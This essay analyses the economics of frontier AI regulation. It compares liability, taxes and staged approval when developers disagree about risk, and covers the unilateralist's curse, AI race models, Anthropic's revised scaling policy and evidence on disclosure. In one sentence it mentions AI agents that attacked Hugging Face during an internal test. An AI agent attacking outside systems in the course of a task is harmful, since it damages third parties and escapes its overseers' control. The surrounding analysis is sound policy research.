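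If A and B are equally common, the best period-one tax rate is about 24.3 per licence. This exceeds the expected harm because developers now expect period two to be untaxed, which makes them even keener to test. A then tests on 8,820 people and B on 15,680, and society's average gain is 30,625, or 98 percent of the best possible. Even if half of all developers shared society's odds and the other half were certain that the harm was low, the best rate would achieve 90 percent. Taxes might do worse with other numbers. The regulator also needs to know how beliefs vary across developers, and each company must be able to pay a tax of more than twice its price. Still, the case against taxes depends more on these practical requirements than on the theorem.

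### Staged approval

Guerreiro and colleagues favour staged approval, which caps period-one sales at the size of the best test, 12,500 users in the example. A and B would both like to sell more, so both sell exactly that many, and society gets its 31,250 (Proposition 6). The regulator therefore doesn't need to ask developers what they expect.

| Rule | Period-one users, A | Society's expected gain, A | Period-one users, B | Society's expected gain, B |
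|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100,000 | −500,000 | 100,000 | −500,000 |
| Ex-post liability | 50,000 | 0 | 100,000 | −125,000 |
| Ex-ante tax at society's estimate | 18,000 | 30,000 | 32,000 | 20,000 |
| Best single tax rate | 8,820 | 30,450 | 15,680 | 30,800 |
| Staged approval | 12,500 | 31,250 | 12,500 | 31,250 |

The cap binds because developers ignore harm to other people, whether or not they are optimistic. If a developer were as exposed as an ordinary household, one licence would do it expected harm of 0.00015, and it would begin to hold back only if its own estimate of that harm were about 67,000 times society's. That is reassuring, given how little anyone knows about what developers expect. Liability is more fragile because a developer's errors affect how much it tests, whether it is too optimistic or too pessimistic. A pessimistic developer that gave the low figure only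 a 20 percent chance would test on about 413 people under full liability, and society would expect to gain only about 10,300.

Martin Weitzman's classic 1974 analysis compared setting a price with setting a quantity when regulators don't know firms' costs. It favoured quantities where a small mistake in the price would cause a large swing in output. Here, the reason to favour a quantity is instead that the regulator can't see what firms believe, and a limit on the number of users holds whatever they believe.

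A regulator can also design a tax that works like a limit. An appendix to the paper describes a tax that is zero if a developer sells exactly the right number of licences and confiscatory if it sells any other number. This also achieves the best outcome, provided the penalty is large enough to deter even the most optimistic developer, so the theorem is about taxes that charge the same amount for each licence. But a regulator that knows the right number might as well write it into a rule.

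### What the regulator has to know

Staged approval relies entirely on the regulator's estimate instead of the developer's. An official who held B's odds would skip the test and approve the product for all 100,000 people at once, and society would do as badly as it does with B under liability. An official who gave the low figure a 20 percent chance would cap the test at 413 people. To set any cap, an official also needs figures for the product's value, the number of testers who would guarantee an answer, and the rate at which smaller tests produce one. The developer probably has better evidence on all of these than she does.

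B could also be right. In the model, disagreements come from different priors, but B's 80 percent might instead rest on internal tests that would convince anybody who saw them. Then everyone should use 80 percent, and releasing the product immediately has an expected gain of 250,000. A regulator that hasn't seen the tests imposes the cap and withdraws the product whenever the trial is inconclusive, which reduces the expected gain to 106,250. Under liability, B would have released the product immediately, without anyone else needing to see the test results.

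Guerreiro and colleagues accept this. They write that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides otherwise disagree little, provided the law can enforce it. Approval becomes more attractive as differences in priors grow. So the choice between liability and approval depends on whether developers are less worried than society because they know more or because they have different priors, and a regulator can't tell which from the difference in worry alone.

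Disclosure would help the regulator find out whether B's optimism comes from evidence or from priors. If B shares its tests and the regulator's estimate moves to 80 percent, the regulator can remove the cap. If the regulator has seen all of B's evidence and still thinks the odds are even, the remaining disagreement comes from priors, and based on society's estimate, the cap should stay.

Staged approval also depends on honest reporting of the trial. The model assumes the result is public, but the developer may run the trial, keep the logs and write the summary. If B could pass off a bad result as a good one, the 12,500-user trial would lead to a full release whenever it produced an answer, good or bad, and society's expected gain would fall from 31,250 to minus 156,250. That is worse than letting B release at once under liability, because B would then at least withdraw once the harm was clear.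 An approval rule without reliable reporting can therefore be worse than no approval rule if it replaces liability rather than adding to it.

### Whose beliefs should count?

All the gains and losses so far are calculated with society's odds, except where B turned out to be right. The paper makes the same choice, citing earlier work by Weyl and by Sandroni and Squintani that judges welfare by the planner's beliefs. The choice isn't neutral, because B's decision to release at once under liability was sensible by B's own beliefs.

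It would be hard to justify using the developer's beliefs instead of society's. Full liability would then be the best policy by definition, since each company would judge the danger it poses to other people. Those people didn't buy the product and may never have heard of it, so it seems right that their estimate should count. The model also assumes, for simplicity, that households and the regulator agree. A real government can be more or less worried about the risk than its public, and the paper gives no rule for that case.

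It helps to see what each set of beliefs implies about the same two policies:

| Chance that harm is low | Test on 12,500, then decide | Release to everyone, withdraw if bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (society) | 31,250 | −125,000 |
| 60% (developer A) | 56,250 | 0 |
| 80% (developer B) | 106,250 | 250,000 |

All three parties prefer requiring the test to banning the product outright, and only B would rather skip it. Skipping the test costs 156,250 if society is right, and requiring it costs 143,750 if B is right. Because these losses are nearly equal, the case for testing in this example depends on finding society's odds more credible than B's. Requiring the test is better than skipping it as long as the chance of low harm is below about 66 percent. For the harms in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, wrongly skipping a test would do far more damage than wrongly requiring one, which would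 strengthen the case for testing even for someone fairly optimistic.

### Assumptions that matter

The paper calls the disagreement "dogmatic", meaning that each side responds to test results but doesn't change its mind merely because the other disagrees. This assumption is reasonable for differences in priors, which may persist for a long time despite shared evidence. But a developer might take a strict cap as a sign that the regulator knows something, and become more careful as a result. The model omits this effect, as well as rival developers, whose decisions can offset one company's caution.

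The paper's model also assumes that a product withdrawn in period two does no further harm. A company that has published an AI model for anyone to download can't prevent further harm by withdrawing it. The paper handles irreversible release by giving period two no weight. The best policy is then to allow products whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest, which would keep the product in the example from ever being released. This treatment is crude because a regulator could learn from a small irreversible release before allowing a larger one.

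Harm in the model also rises in proportion to the number of users, so a cap at one-eighth of the population prevents seven-eighths of the period-one harm. This assumption fits fraud or political manipulation much better than it fits a catastrophe, where one customer who wanted a biological weapon could do most of the damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so even a cap of zero customers wouldn't have stopped them. A very rare harm might also not appear among 12,500 testers, or even 50,000.

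### Other models, other answers

Some economists reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about learning. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Gans (2025) studies a choice between technologies with uncertain external harms and finds that an unrestricted ex-ante tax achieves the best outcome. Gans's analysis leaves out private disagreement about the harm, which is what makes the tax fail in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, so the two results don't contradict each other.

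Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in the same summary, assume that society learns about the risk of disaster over time whether or not anybody uses the technology, which favours waiting. In the example, if society learned the answer before period two without anyone using the product, it could ban use in period one and still expect to gain 125,000, four times the expected gain from the best test. Laboratory research and tests by outside experts might supply some of that knowledge without exposing the public. Altman assumes the opposite, that companies must "ship product and learn", and the case for a trial on real users depends on his being at least partly right.

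Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) study a regulator that doesn't know how a company learns. They find a cap that changes as evidence comes in is the most robust to this uncertainty. It addresses a weakness of the single cap, which requires the regulator to know in advance how informative a test of each size will be.

### When companies can't pay

The results on liability so far assume that a developer can pay for whatever harm it does. Limited liability caps the developer's losses, and the paper sets the cap at the revenue from sales in the same period. With this cap, liability fails even when everyone agrees about the risk.

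A developer that shares society's even odds of a harm of 5 or 25 earns 10 on each licence. Under liability, it pays 5 if the harm is 5 but only 10 if the harm is 25. It expects to pay 7.5 and keep 2.5, so it sells to all 100,000 people without a test. An ex-ante tax does somewhat better. The regulator would like to charge 15 but can collect only the 10 the developer earns. Adding testers therefore costs the developer nothing, and it keeps adding them until it has the 50,000 that guarantee an answer. The final release decision is still right. The cap of 12,500 works as before because it requires no payment.

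Mandatory insurance might fill the gap, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. Courts may also struggle to measure the harm or trace it to a particular model. For harms above a billion dollars, these problems may weaken liability more than optimism does.

### Why the authors changed their advice

In the first version of the paper (November 2023), Guerreiro and colleagues instead argued for mandatory testing combined with liability, and found that regulatory approval alone was not enough. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024) told a general audience that single measures, such as safety tests similar to clinical trials, were unlikely to work.

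In that version, developers and society had the same beliefs, and a test fully revealed the harm. Once the regulator required a test, even limited liability led the developer to withdraw a harmful product, because selling it would bring no profit. Approval alone was not enough because the developer also chose how novel to make its product. A developer that bore little of the harm would build something too risky, and the regulator could only judge the finished product.

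Disagreement undermines this advice when a test is inconclusive. In the example, a compulsory test on 12,500 people, followed by full liability, is inconclusive half the time. Developer A then still expects harm of 13 and withdraws, but Developer B still expects 9 and sells to everyone, and society's expected gain drops to minus 93,750.

In September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues added disagreement between developers and society to their model and switched to recommending testing plus approval, which they compared to the regulation of medicines. They called it only second best, because developers could still choose too much novelty. A regulator could threaten to reject every product with the wrong level of novelty, but the threat isn't credible, because once a company has built something useful, the regulator is better off allowing it.

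By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had dropped the choice of novelty from their main model, and they said that staged approval achieves the social optimum. This claim is stronger than their earlier one, but it covers only how to release a product that already exists, not whether the developer should have built it. That omission is serious for frontier developers, since much of the current debate is about how fast to build more capable models.

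### Restricted releases and sandboxes in practice

The authors recall that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, as the kind of voluntary test their model predicts.

Anthropic's delay is consistent with the model, but the model has more trouble explaining the motive. In the model, an unregulated developer holds back only when it expects its own losses from harm to exceed its revenue. If Anthropic were only as exposed as an ordinary household, it would have needed an absurdly high estimate of the danger to hold back. It must therefore have had more at stake than a household does, perhaps through its reputation or possible lawsuits, or it cared about other people's losses. The model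 also leaves out the time that the delay gave Anthropic's partners to strengthen their defences.

The paper's official examples of staged release are regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have followed. But the OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* describes firms that receive a waiver from particular legal requirements so they can experiment. These firms enter a sandbox to escape a rule, whereas the developer in the model faces a limit it would rather avoid. The model fits better with the argument in *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* that sandboxes matter mainly for what they teach policymakers.

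Guerreiro and colleagues see the European Union as leaning towards limits on quantity. Its AI Act bans some uses and provides for sandboxes and testing in Articles 57 and 60. They see the United States as relying on lawsuits and existing enforcement after harm occurs, which makes sense if developers understand the risks better than officials do. The contrast is useful but rough, since California's SB 53 fits neither approach. It requires developers to disclose some of the evidence a regulator would need to choose between a cap and a liability rule.

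## Why can the least worried developer set the risk for everyone?

The model by Guerreiro and colleagues has a single developer, so no rival can undo its caution. In practice, several companies can build much the same system. If four of them think it is too dangerous to release and the fifth disagrees, the fifth releases it anyway, so only that company's estimate of the harm affects whether the public gets the system.

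### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Even when every member wants the common good and is as likely to overrate the step as to underrate it, the group takes the step too often, because the member with the most favourable estimate decides whether it happens.

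Take the licence from the earlier example, worth 10 to its user and with an expected harm of 15 to everyone else. Let each developer face full liability, so that it releases only if it expects harm below 10. Each makes its own estimate of the harm, which misses 15 by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. A developer releases wrongly if its estimate is more than one standard deviation too low, which has a probability *p* of about 16 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* developers releases is

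1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This comes to 58 percent with five developers and 82 percent with ten. The lowest of five estimates averages about 9, and the lowest of ten about 7, though nobody is biased. (Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. It took one grazier, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm.)

AI developers' errors are surely not independent. The companies hire from one another, train models in similar ways and run many of the same tests. Shared errors make a lone optimist less likely:

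| Developers | Independent errors | Correlation of one half | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

But correlation also makes agreement less reassuring. Five developers with independent errors would all wrongly approve the product about once in 10,000 cases, while five with identical errors would do so 16 percent of the time. The average number of wrong releases is about 0.8 out of five either way. So correlation helps when a single release does all the damage, as when a company publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, but not when each release adds its own harm.

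The curse matters only if developers give weight to other people's losses. Without liability or much conscience, all five would release the product however much harm they expected. The curse is the problem that remains after a government has corrected their incentives.

A developer that understood its position could correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it estimate the harm on the assumption that it is the only one in favour. In their illustration, where the true values of projects vary as much as the errors do, each of four agents should act only if the project looks good by at least one standard deviation. In the licence example, that means releasing only if the benefit seems to exceed the harm by at least 5. The chance that at least one of four developers wrongly releases a product then falls from 50 percent to 9 percent, but some good products are held back too. Few managers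 would treat being alone in their optimism as a reason to doubt it.

The best objection is historical, and Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose peers would have voted against them, and Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues might have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies often suppressed dissent so heavily that some extra unilateralism did them good. So the right amount of deference depends on what else restrains people, and rather little restrains a company in a commercial race.

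Giving every developer a veto would not help either, because the most worried developer would then decide. If the expected harm were 5 instead of 15, releasing the licence would be right, but there would again be a 58 percent chance that at least one of five developers wrongly blocked it.

### Who ends up running an AI company

Besides random error, another reason to expect optimists in charge is that people choose their projects and tend to choose the ones they overrate. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that this happens even to rational people, provided their priors differ. Someone who picks the action that seems most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than to have underestimated them. The arithmetic resembles that of the curse, except that one person makes all the estimates. If someone chooses among five equally good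 projects, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 5, they will on average pick one that looks about 6 better than it is.

AI companies don't seem to fit this pattern at first. Anthropic's leaders have long warned of great danger, and in the year Altman helped found OpenAI, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. If selection favoured people who think AI is safe, these people would not be running AI companies.

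But Van den Steen's result concerns the success of the chosen action, which needn't mean the safety of the technology. A founder who thinks AI is very dangerous may start a company because she expects it to improve the outcome. Selection would inflate that estimate, because someone equally frightened who doubted she could help would stay out. Van den Steen also finds that people in his model disproportionately believe they will outperform others. In a worried founder, this might appear as too much faith in her own safeguards or in her influence over rivals.

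Nobody seems to have measured this among AI developers, so it remains a plausible guess. It suggests that a regulator would learn little by asking a company how dangerous AI is in general. The regulator would learn more by asking how much harm the company expects from its own model with its own safeguards, and why it expects less than from a competitor's. Bostrom and colleagues see a related problem with polling only those able to act. Some people lack the ability because they judged the project a bad idea and never pursued it.

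### What rivals know about one another

Competition also gives developers a reason to hurry, however optimistic they are, because somebody else may get there first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race in which the winner builds the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A number *e*, for enmity, measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

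With two teams, full enmity and *μ* equal to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0 percent if no team knows any capability, even its own;
- 33 percent if each team knows only its own;
- 42 percent if each team knows everyone's.

When capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can maintain while staying ahead. If it exceeded that limit, the runner-up would find it worth cutting its own precautions to overtake. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of at most 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

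Making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk of disaster, compared with each team knowing only its own. This is the comparison that matters for policy, because a disclosure rule can't make developers forget their own progress. With enmity (*e*) and *μ* both at 0.5, two teams face a 78 percent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 67 percent if everything is public. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about capabilities is therefore too strong. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception for low enmity and low *μ*, but their formulas make public knowledge safer whenever *μ* is below *e* and enmity is less than total.

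In this model, the teams learn how far along their rivals are. They already agree on how dangerous it is to skimp on safety, so the result is not an argument against sharing evidence of danger.

The teams also choose once and can't respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Although the firms care only about profit, they may still hold back together, which the paper calls pacing.

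Whether firms pace themselves or race depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike during a race. With one set of values from the paper, permanent pacing is impossible if the hazard is below 0.5. If it is above 1, pacing can last, but unconditional racing can't. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader facing a rival that never slows would earn only about 1.5 percent less by slowing down for a while than by racing, but that difference is enough to keep it racing.

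Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms agree about the hazard. If they disagree, the same reasoning implies that the less worried firm determines whether both race. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.4 expects to do better by racing than by pacing jointly, however its rival responds. The rival puts the hazard at 0.9 and would gladly have paced, but because the first firm will race anyway, it does better to race as well.

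Secrecy makes pacing harder still, because a firm that speeds up in private can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of hazards, pacing may therefore survive only if firms see each other's progress soon enough. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formula makes the longest tolerable delay in seeing that progress about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. So firms that think a race is only moderately dangerous need to see each other's progress sooner than firms that think it is very dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators placed inside companies, such as METR's, could shorten the delay.

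Information has different effects in these two models because developers use it differently. In a one-off race, developers have a reason to cut corners when they see that a rival is close. If they are instead trying to hold back together, they can use the information to check that a rival is keeping to the agreement, which gives them a reason to keep to it too.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development less often when the risk to themselves was high, but unsafe choices persisted even when that risk was substantial. Their choices also depended on their position in the race and on what rivals did. Chief executives may behave differently from players in a game, but the finding is some evidence against the idea that fear alone would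 slow everyone down.

### Why more firms can mean less information

Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that a regulator may learn less from ten competing firms that understand a technology than from one, even though she has more sources to question.

In the model, an incumbent dominates the existing market and a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology. Every firm knows how good each firm's new product would be, but the regulator doesn't. The best product takes the whole market, and society is harmed if even the best one is poor. The firms can only make recommendations, which they can't back with proof.

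An entrant earns nothing unless the regulator approves, so it recommends approval whenever its product would win, however bad that product is. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from the entrant's recommendation. The incumbent has profits to lose, so the regulator can believe it when it favours the new technology. But the incumbent will favour the technology only if it expects to win the new market itself, which is less likely when there are more entrants.

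Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than what people use now, and the regulator is cautious enough to refuse unless someone credible persuades her:

| Firms | Chance that the best new product is an improvement | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

With enough competitors, a less cautious regulator switches to approving products by default, so her mistakes become approving harmful products rather than rejecting safe ones. The incumbent could warn her that a product is harmful, but once an entrant has lobbied for it, the warning no longer changes her decision.

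Two assumptions may limit how well this result applies to AI. Callander and Li assume that firms stay silent when they have nothing to gain. With three or more firms, there is another equilibrium in which all of them tell the truth, but it requires losing firms to lobby for the winner. More seriously, the incumbent in their model is credible only because harmful products are also unprofitable. A frontier AI model could be extremely profitable and still raise the risk of a catastrophe for outsiders. In that case, an established developer's advice would deserve little more trust than a newcomer's.

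Callander and Li note that their model also excludes innovations for which firms can hand over hard information. Competition makes a firm's recommendation less valuable, but a regulator can still use a test log from a biased company. So the more rivals there are, the more rules should require evidence rather than rely on opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which may make that evidence harder to get.

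### Anthropic's conditional commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy because of what it feared its rivals would do. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise on the grounds that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

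Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to the second, more demanding list only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same standards. The July 2026 version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

If the least worried of five developers is going to release a system anyway, restraint by the most worried one won't keep it off the market. A pause by the leader is different, because the risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on the most capable system in existence, so pausing lowers the risk until a rival catches up. The delay can be useful if the company is well ahead, but there is almost none when a company in the middle of the pack pauses.

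The promise now depends on Anthropic's opinion of other companies. If Anthropic has four relevant rivals and thinks each has an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is only 41 percent, so a company that wanted a reason to continue could usually find one. If every developer adopted the same condition, each could wait for the others without breaking its promise. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment, and that some now think such commitments are worthless.

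Better information about rivals could make the conditional promise more valuable. If verified reports raised Anthropic's confidence in each rival from 80 to 97 percent, its confidence in all four would rise from 41 to 89 percent. The policy acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

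### What a disclosure rule has to reach

If the least worried developer sets the risk, a rule that leaves out one capable company may leave out the one most likely to release a dangerous model. For example, if ten developers each have an independent chance of about 16 percent of making a mistaken release, and a rule prevents all such releases by the developers it covers, covering the first developer reduces the overall chance of a mistaken release only from 82 to 79 percent. Covering the tenth reduces it from 16 percent to zero. This is a concern with revenue thresholds such as SB 53's, which exempt a small company with a very capable model from the heavier duties. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears among countries, and the most permissive country decides.

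Under SB 53, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a model, which is too late for its rivals' doubts to affect the decision. If five developers in the licence example pooled their estimates before deciding and acted on the average, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 58 percent to about 1 percent. If their errors had a correlation of one half, the chance would fall less, from 41 percent to about 10 percent, because pooling can't remove a mistake they all share.

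Pooling information works best when developers disagree because they have different information. Developers with different priors can read the same files and still disagree, so someone needs the authority to decide. Bostrom and colleagues propose a norm of "comply in action, defy in thought", under which a developer keeps its opinion but accepts a group decision, such as a majority vote. In the example with independent errors, a majority vote among the five developers would wrongly release the product about 3 percent of the time. A vote limited to developers would still exclude the people who bear the external harm.

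Disclosure rules also need to separate evidence of danger from details of progress and technology. Rivals need the evidence to correct their own estimates, but detailed news of progress may speed up a race, and technical details can help a thief. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in its war games, and it supports mandatory transparency even if only government officials see the results. The separation isn't always possible, since a test showing that a model can help to build a weapon also shows how capable it is. But a developer deciding whether to keep pacing its own development needs to know whether its rival has sped up, and an official or an embedded evaluator could tell it that without revealing the rival's training methods.

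## When do developers look for danger and tell others what they find?

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will publish evidence about their products even when no law requires it, because outsiders will assume the worst about a company that stays silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. If the argument held for frontier AI, disclosure rules would add little.

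Suppose five developers have each tested a model, and the risk scores are 1 (the safest), 2, 3, 4 and 5. A developer can publish its score with proof or say nothing, but it can't fake a result. Customers and officials know that the scores run from 1 to 5 but not which developer has which score, and every developer wants them to think its model is safe.

Suppose five developers have scores from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). If all five keep quiet, outsiders assume the average, 3, for each of them. That is worse than the true scores of the developers with a 1 and a 2, so they publish. The average among the silent is now 4, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. That raises the average to 4.5, and the developer with a 4 publishes. Everyone can then work out that the last developer has a 5. Economists call this unravelling, and it requires only that outsiders be suspicious of developers who stay silent.

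### Where unravelling stops

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) what happens when outsiders aren't sure that a silent company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are many developers, with the five scores equally common, but half of the developers have never run the test. The untested ones have nothing to publish, and their average risk is 3. If the tested developers with a 4 or a 5 also keep quiet, the average risk among the silent is

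(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.7 ≈ 3.4

A developer with a 3 still prefers to publish, but one with a 4 or a 5 now does better to stay silent. Outsiders are as suspicious as before and calculate correctly, but they treat the most dangerous developer almost as well as an average one. This hurts honest untested developers, because outsiders assume 3.4 for them instead of 3.

A few untested developers are enough to produce this result. If a tenth have no score, only developers with a 5 hide theirs, and outsiders assume a score of about 4.3 for any developer that stays silent. Once more than a sixth have no score, developers with a 4 hide theirs too. In frontier AI, the untested share is surely higher than that for many dangers, because the tests are new and companies run different ones. If an official knew just which tests a company had begun, a tested company could no longer pass for an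 untested one, and unravelling could start again.

Publishing a risk report can also hurt a developer by helping rivals, giving evidence to people who want to sue, or showing an attacker where the safeguards are weak. In the earlier example of five developers who all have scores, suppose that publishing hurts each of them as much as looking 1.2 points more dangerous would. Starting from general silence, the developers with a 1 and a 2 still publish. Outsiders then assume a score of 4 for the rest. For the developer with a 3, publishing would be as bad as a score of 4.2, which is worse than the assumed 4, so it keeps quiet, and outsiders can't tell its fairly ordinary model from the most dangerous one. Confidential reporting to an authority could reduce this harm, though it wouldn't help where nobody has run a test.

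The argument also requires that outsiders can verify what developers disclose. If outsiders can't check a score, all five developers will claim a 1, and outsiders will rightly ignore them and go on assuming 3. Unraveling can happen with a log of tests that someone else can repeat, but not with a chief executive's statement that the company takes safety seriously.

Market pressure can get developers to disclose only the facts that buyers care about, such as whether a model works. When the harm would fall on people other than the buyers, suspicion has to come from officials, insurers, investors with ethical concerns or a frightened public.

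### When a developer sincerely disagrees

The developers discussed so far hide results for selfish reasons. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study an adviser who has the same goals as the decision maker but starts from a different prior, and this adviser also hides evidence.

In their model, the decision maker wants to match her action to some unknown fact, and the adviser wants her to match it too. He chooses how hard to look for evidence, and the harder he looks, the more likely he is to find some. He can withhold what he finds but can't falsify it. Each knows what the other expects.

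Suppose the decision maker is a regulator who expects harm of 15 from each licence, as society did in the earlier licence example, while developer B expects 9. Suppose also that harm can now take any value and that a test is about as reliable as either party's prior, so each party who sees the result moves its estimate halfway towards it. If the result is 21, B's estimate rises to 15, and the regulator's would rise to 18 if she saw it. B sincerely thinks 18 is too high and that showing her the test would lead to a needlessly strict decision. If B says nothing, her estimate stays close to 15, which B now thinks is exactly right.

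The regulator expects this, so she treats silence as mildly bad news. If B has an even chance of getting a result, and the two priors and the test each have a standard deviation of 5, she raises her estimate to about 15.8 when B shows her nothing. B then hides results between roughly 17 and 29 and shows her everything else. It would show a result of 35, for example, because that would alarm B too. The regulator expects B to hide 38 percent of the results it gets, while B, which thinks bad results are unlikely, expects to hide only 14 percent.

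Disagreement also helps, because it gives the developer two reasons to look for evidence. On average, B expects the test to come out at 9 and bring the regulator down from 15 to 12. A developer that agreed with the regulator would expect no such shift. B also wants evidence to show because the regulator marks it down for silence. Che and Kartik call these the motives to persuade and to avoid prejudice. They find that a decision maker who can choose among advisers should pick one who disagrees with her at least a little, because slight disagreement prompts a worthwhile amount of extra effort and very little hiding.

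An adviser who makes the decision himself has neither motive, because he has nobody to persuade. A developer is in this position under liability, where it decides on release alone. Under staged approval it has to convince an official, which may make an optimistic developer test more than it otherwise would, while also giving it a reason to withhold what it finds.

A developer that wants to sell but isn't optimistic lacks the motive to persuade. Che and Kartik find that people search harder when they believe the facts will support what they want than when they doubt it. By that logic, an optimistic company that wants to release its model would search fairly hard for evidence and show it selectively. Unfortunately for frontier AI, a company that privately fears its model is dangerous would have the least reason to check.

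The model also assumes that the regulator knows what the developer expects, which she doesn't in practice. If she believed that B expected 14 when it really expected 9, she would be too trusting when it said nothing.

### What AI developers actually publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on disclosure by AI companies. It is the third edition of a project that scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described it as the current edition in October 2026. The questions cover the data and computing power that go into a model, the model itself (including its risks), and how people use it. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreed 89 percent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion.

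The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Five of the 100 questions concern risk: whether the company discloses which risks it considered, its own risk tests, enough code to repeat them, which outsiders tested the model before release, and which it hired to assess risk. The results for frontier developers were:

| Developer | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Risk questions met, out of 5 |
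|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 3 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | New | 0 |

IBM, which builds smaller models for businesses, scored 95 and met all five.

Part of the fall in the average comes from changes in the questions and in the companies scored. Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions for 2025 to make them harder and more up to date. Fifty-five were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and nine stayed the same. They also scored a different set of companies, four of them for the first time. Some of the decline is real, since a few companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

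Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled its answers from public material, which may have lowered its score by a few points.

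The most useful comparison for studying beliefs about risk is between tests of what models can do and tests of the harm they might cause. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a product, while published risks could invite lawsuits. We would expect this gap if companies have more reason to disclose good news than bad, but also if many of them hadn't tested much for risk. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, and the silent companies Dye describes rely on that confusion.

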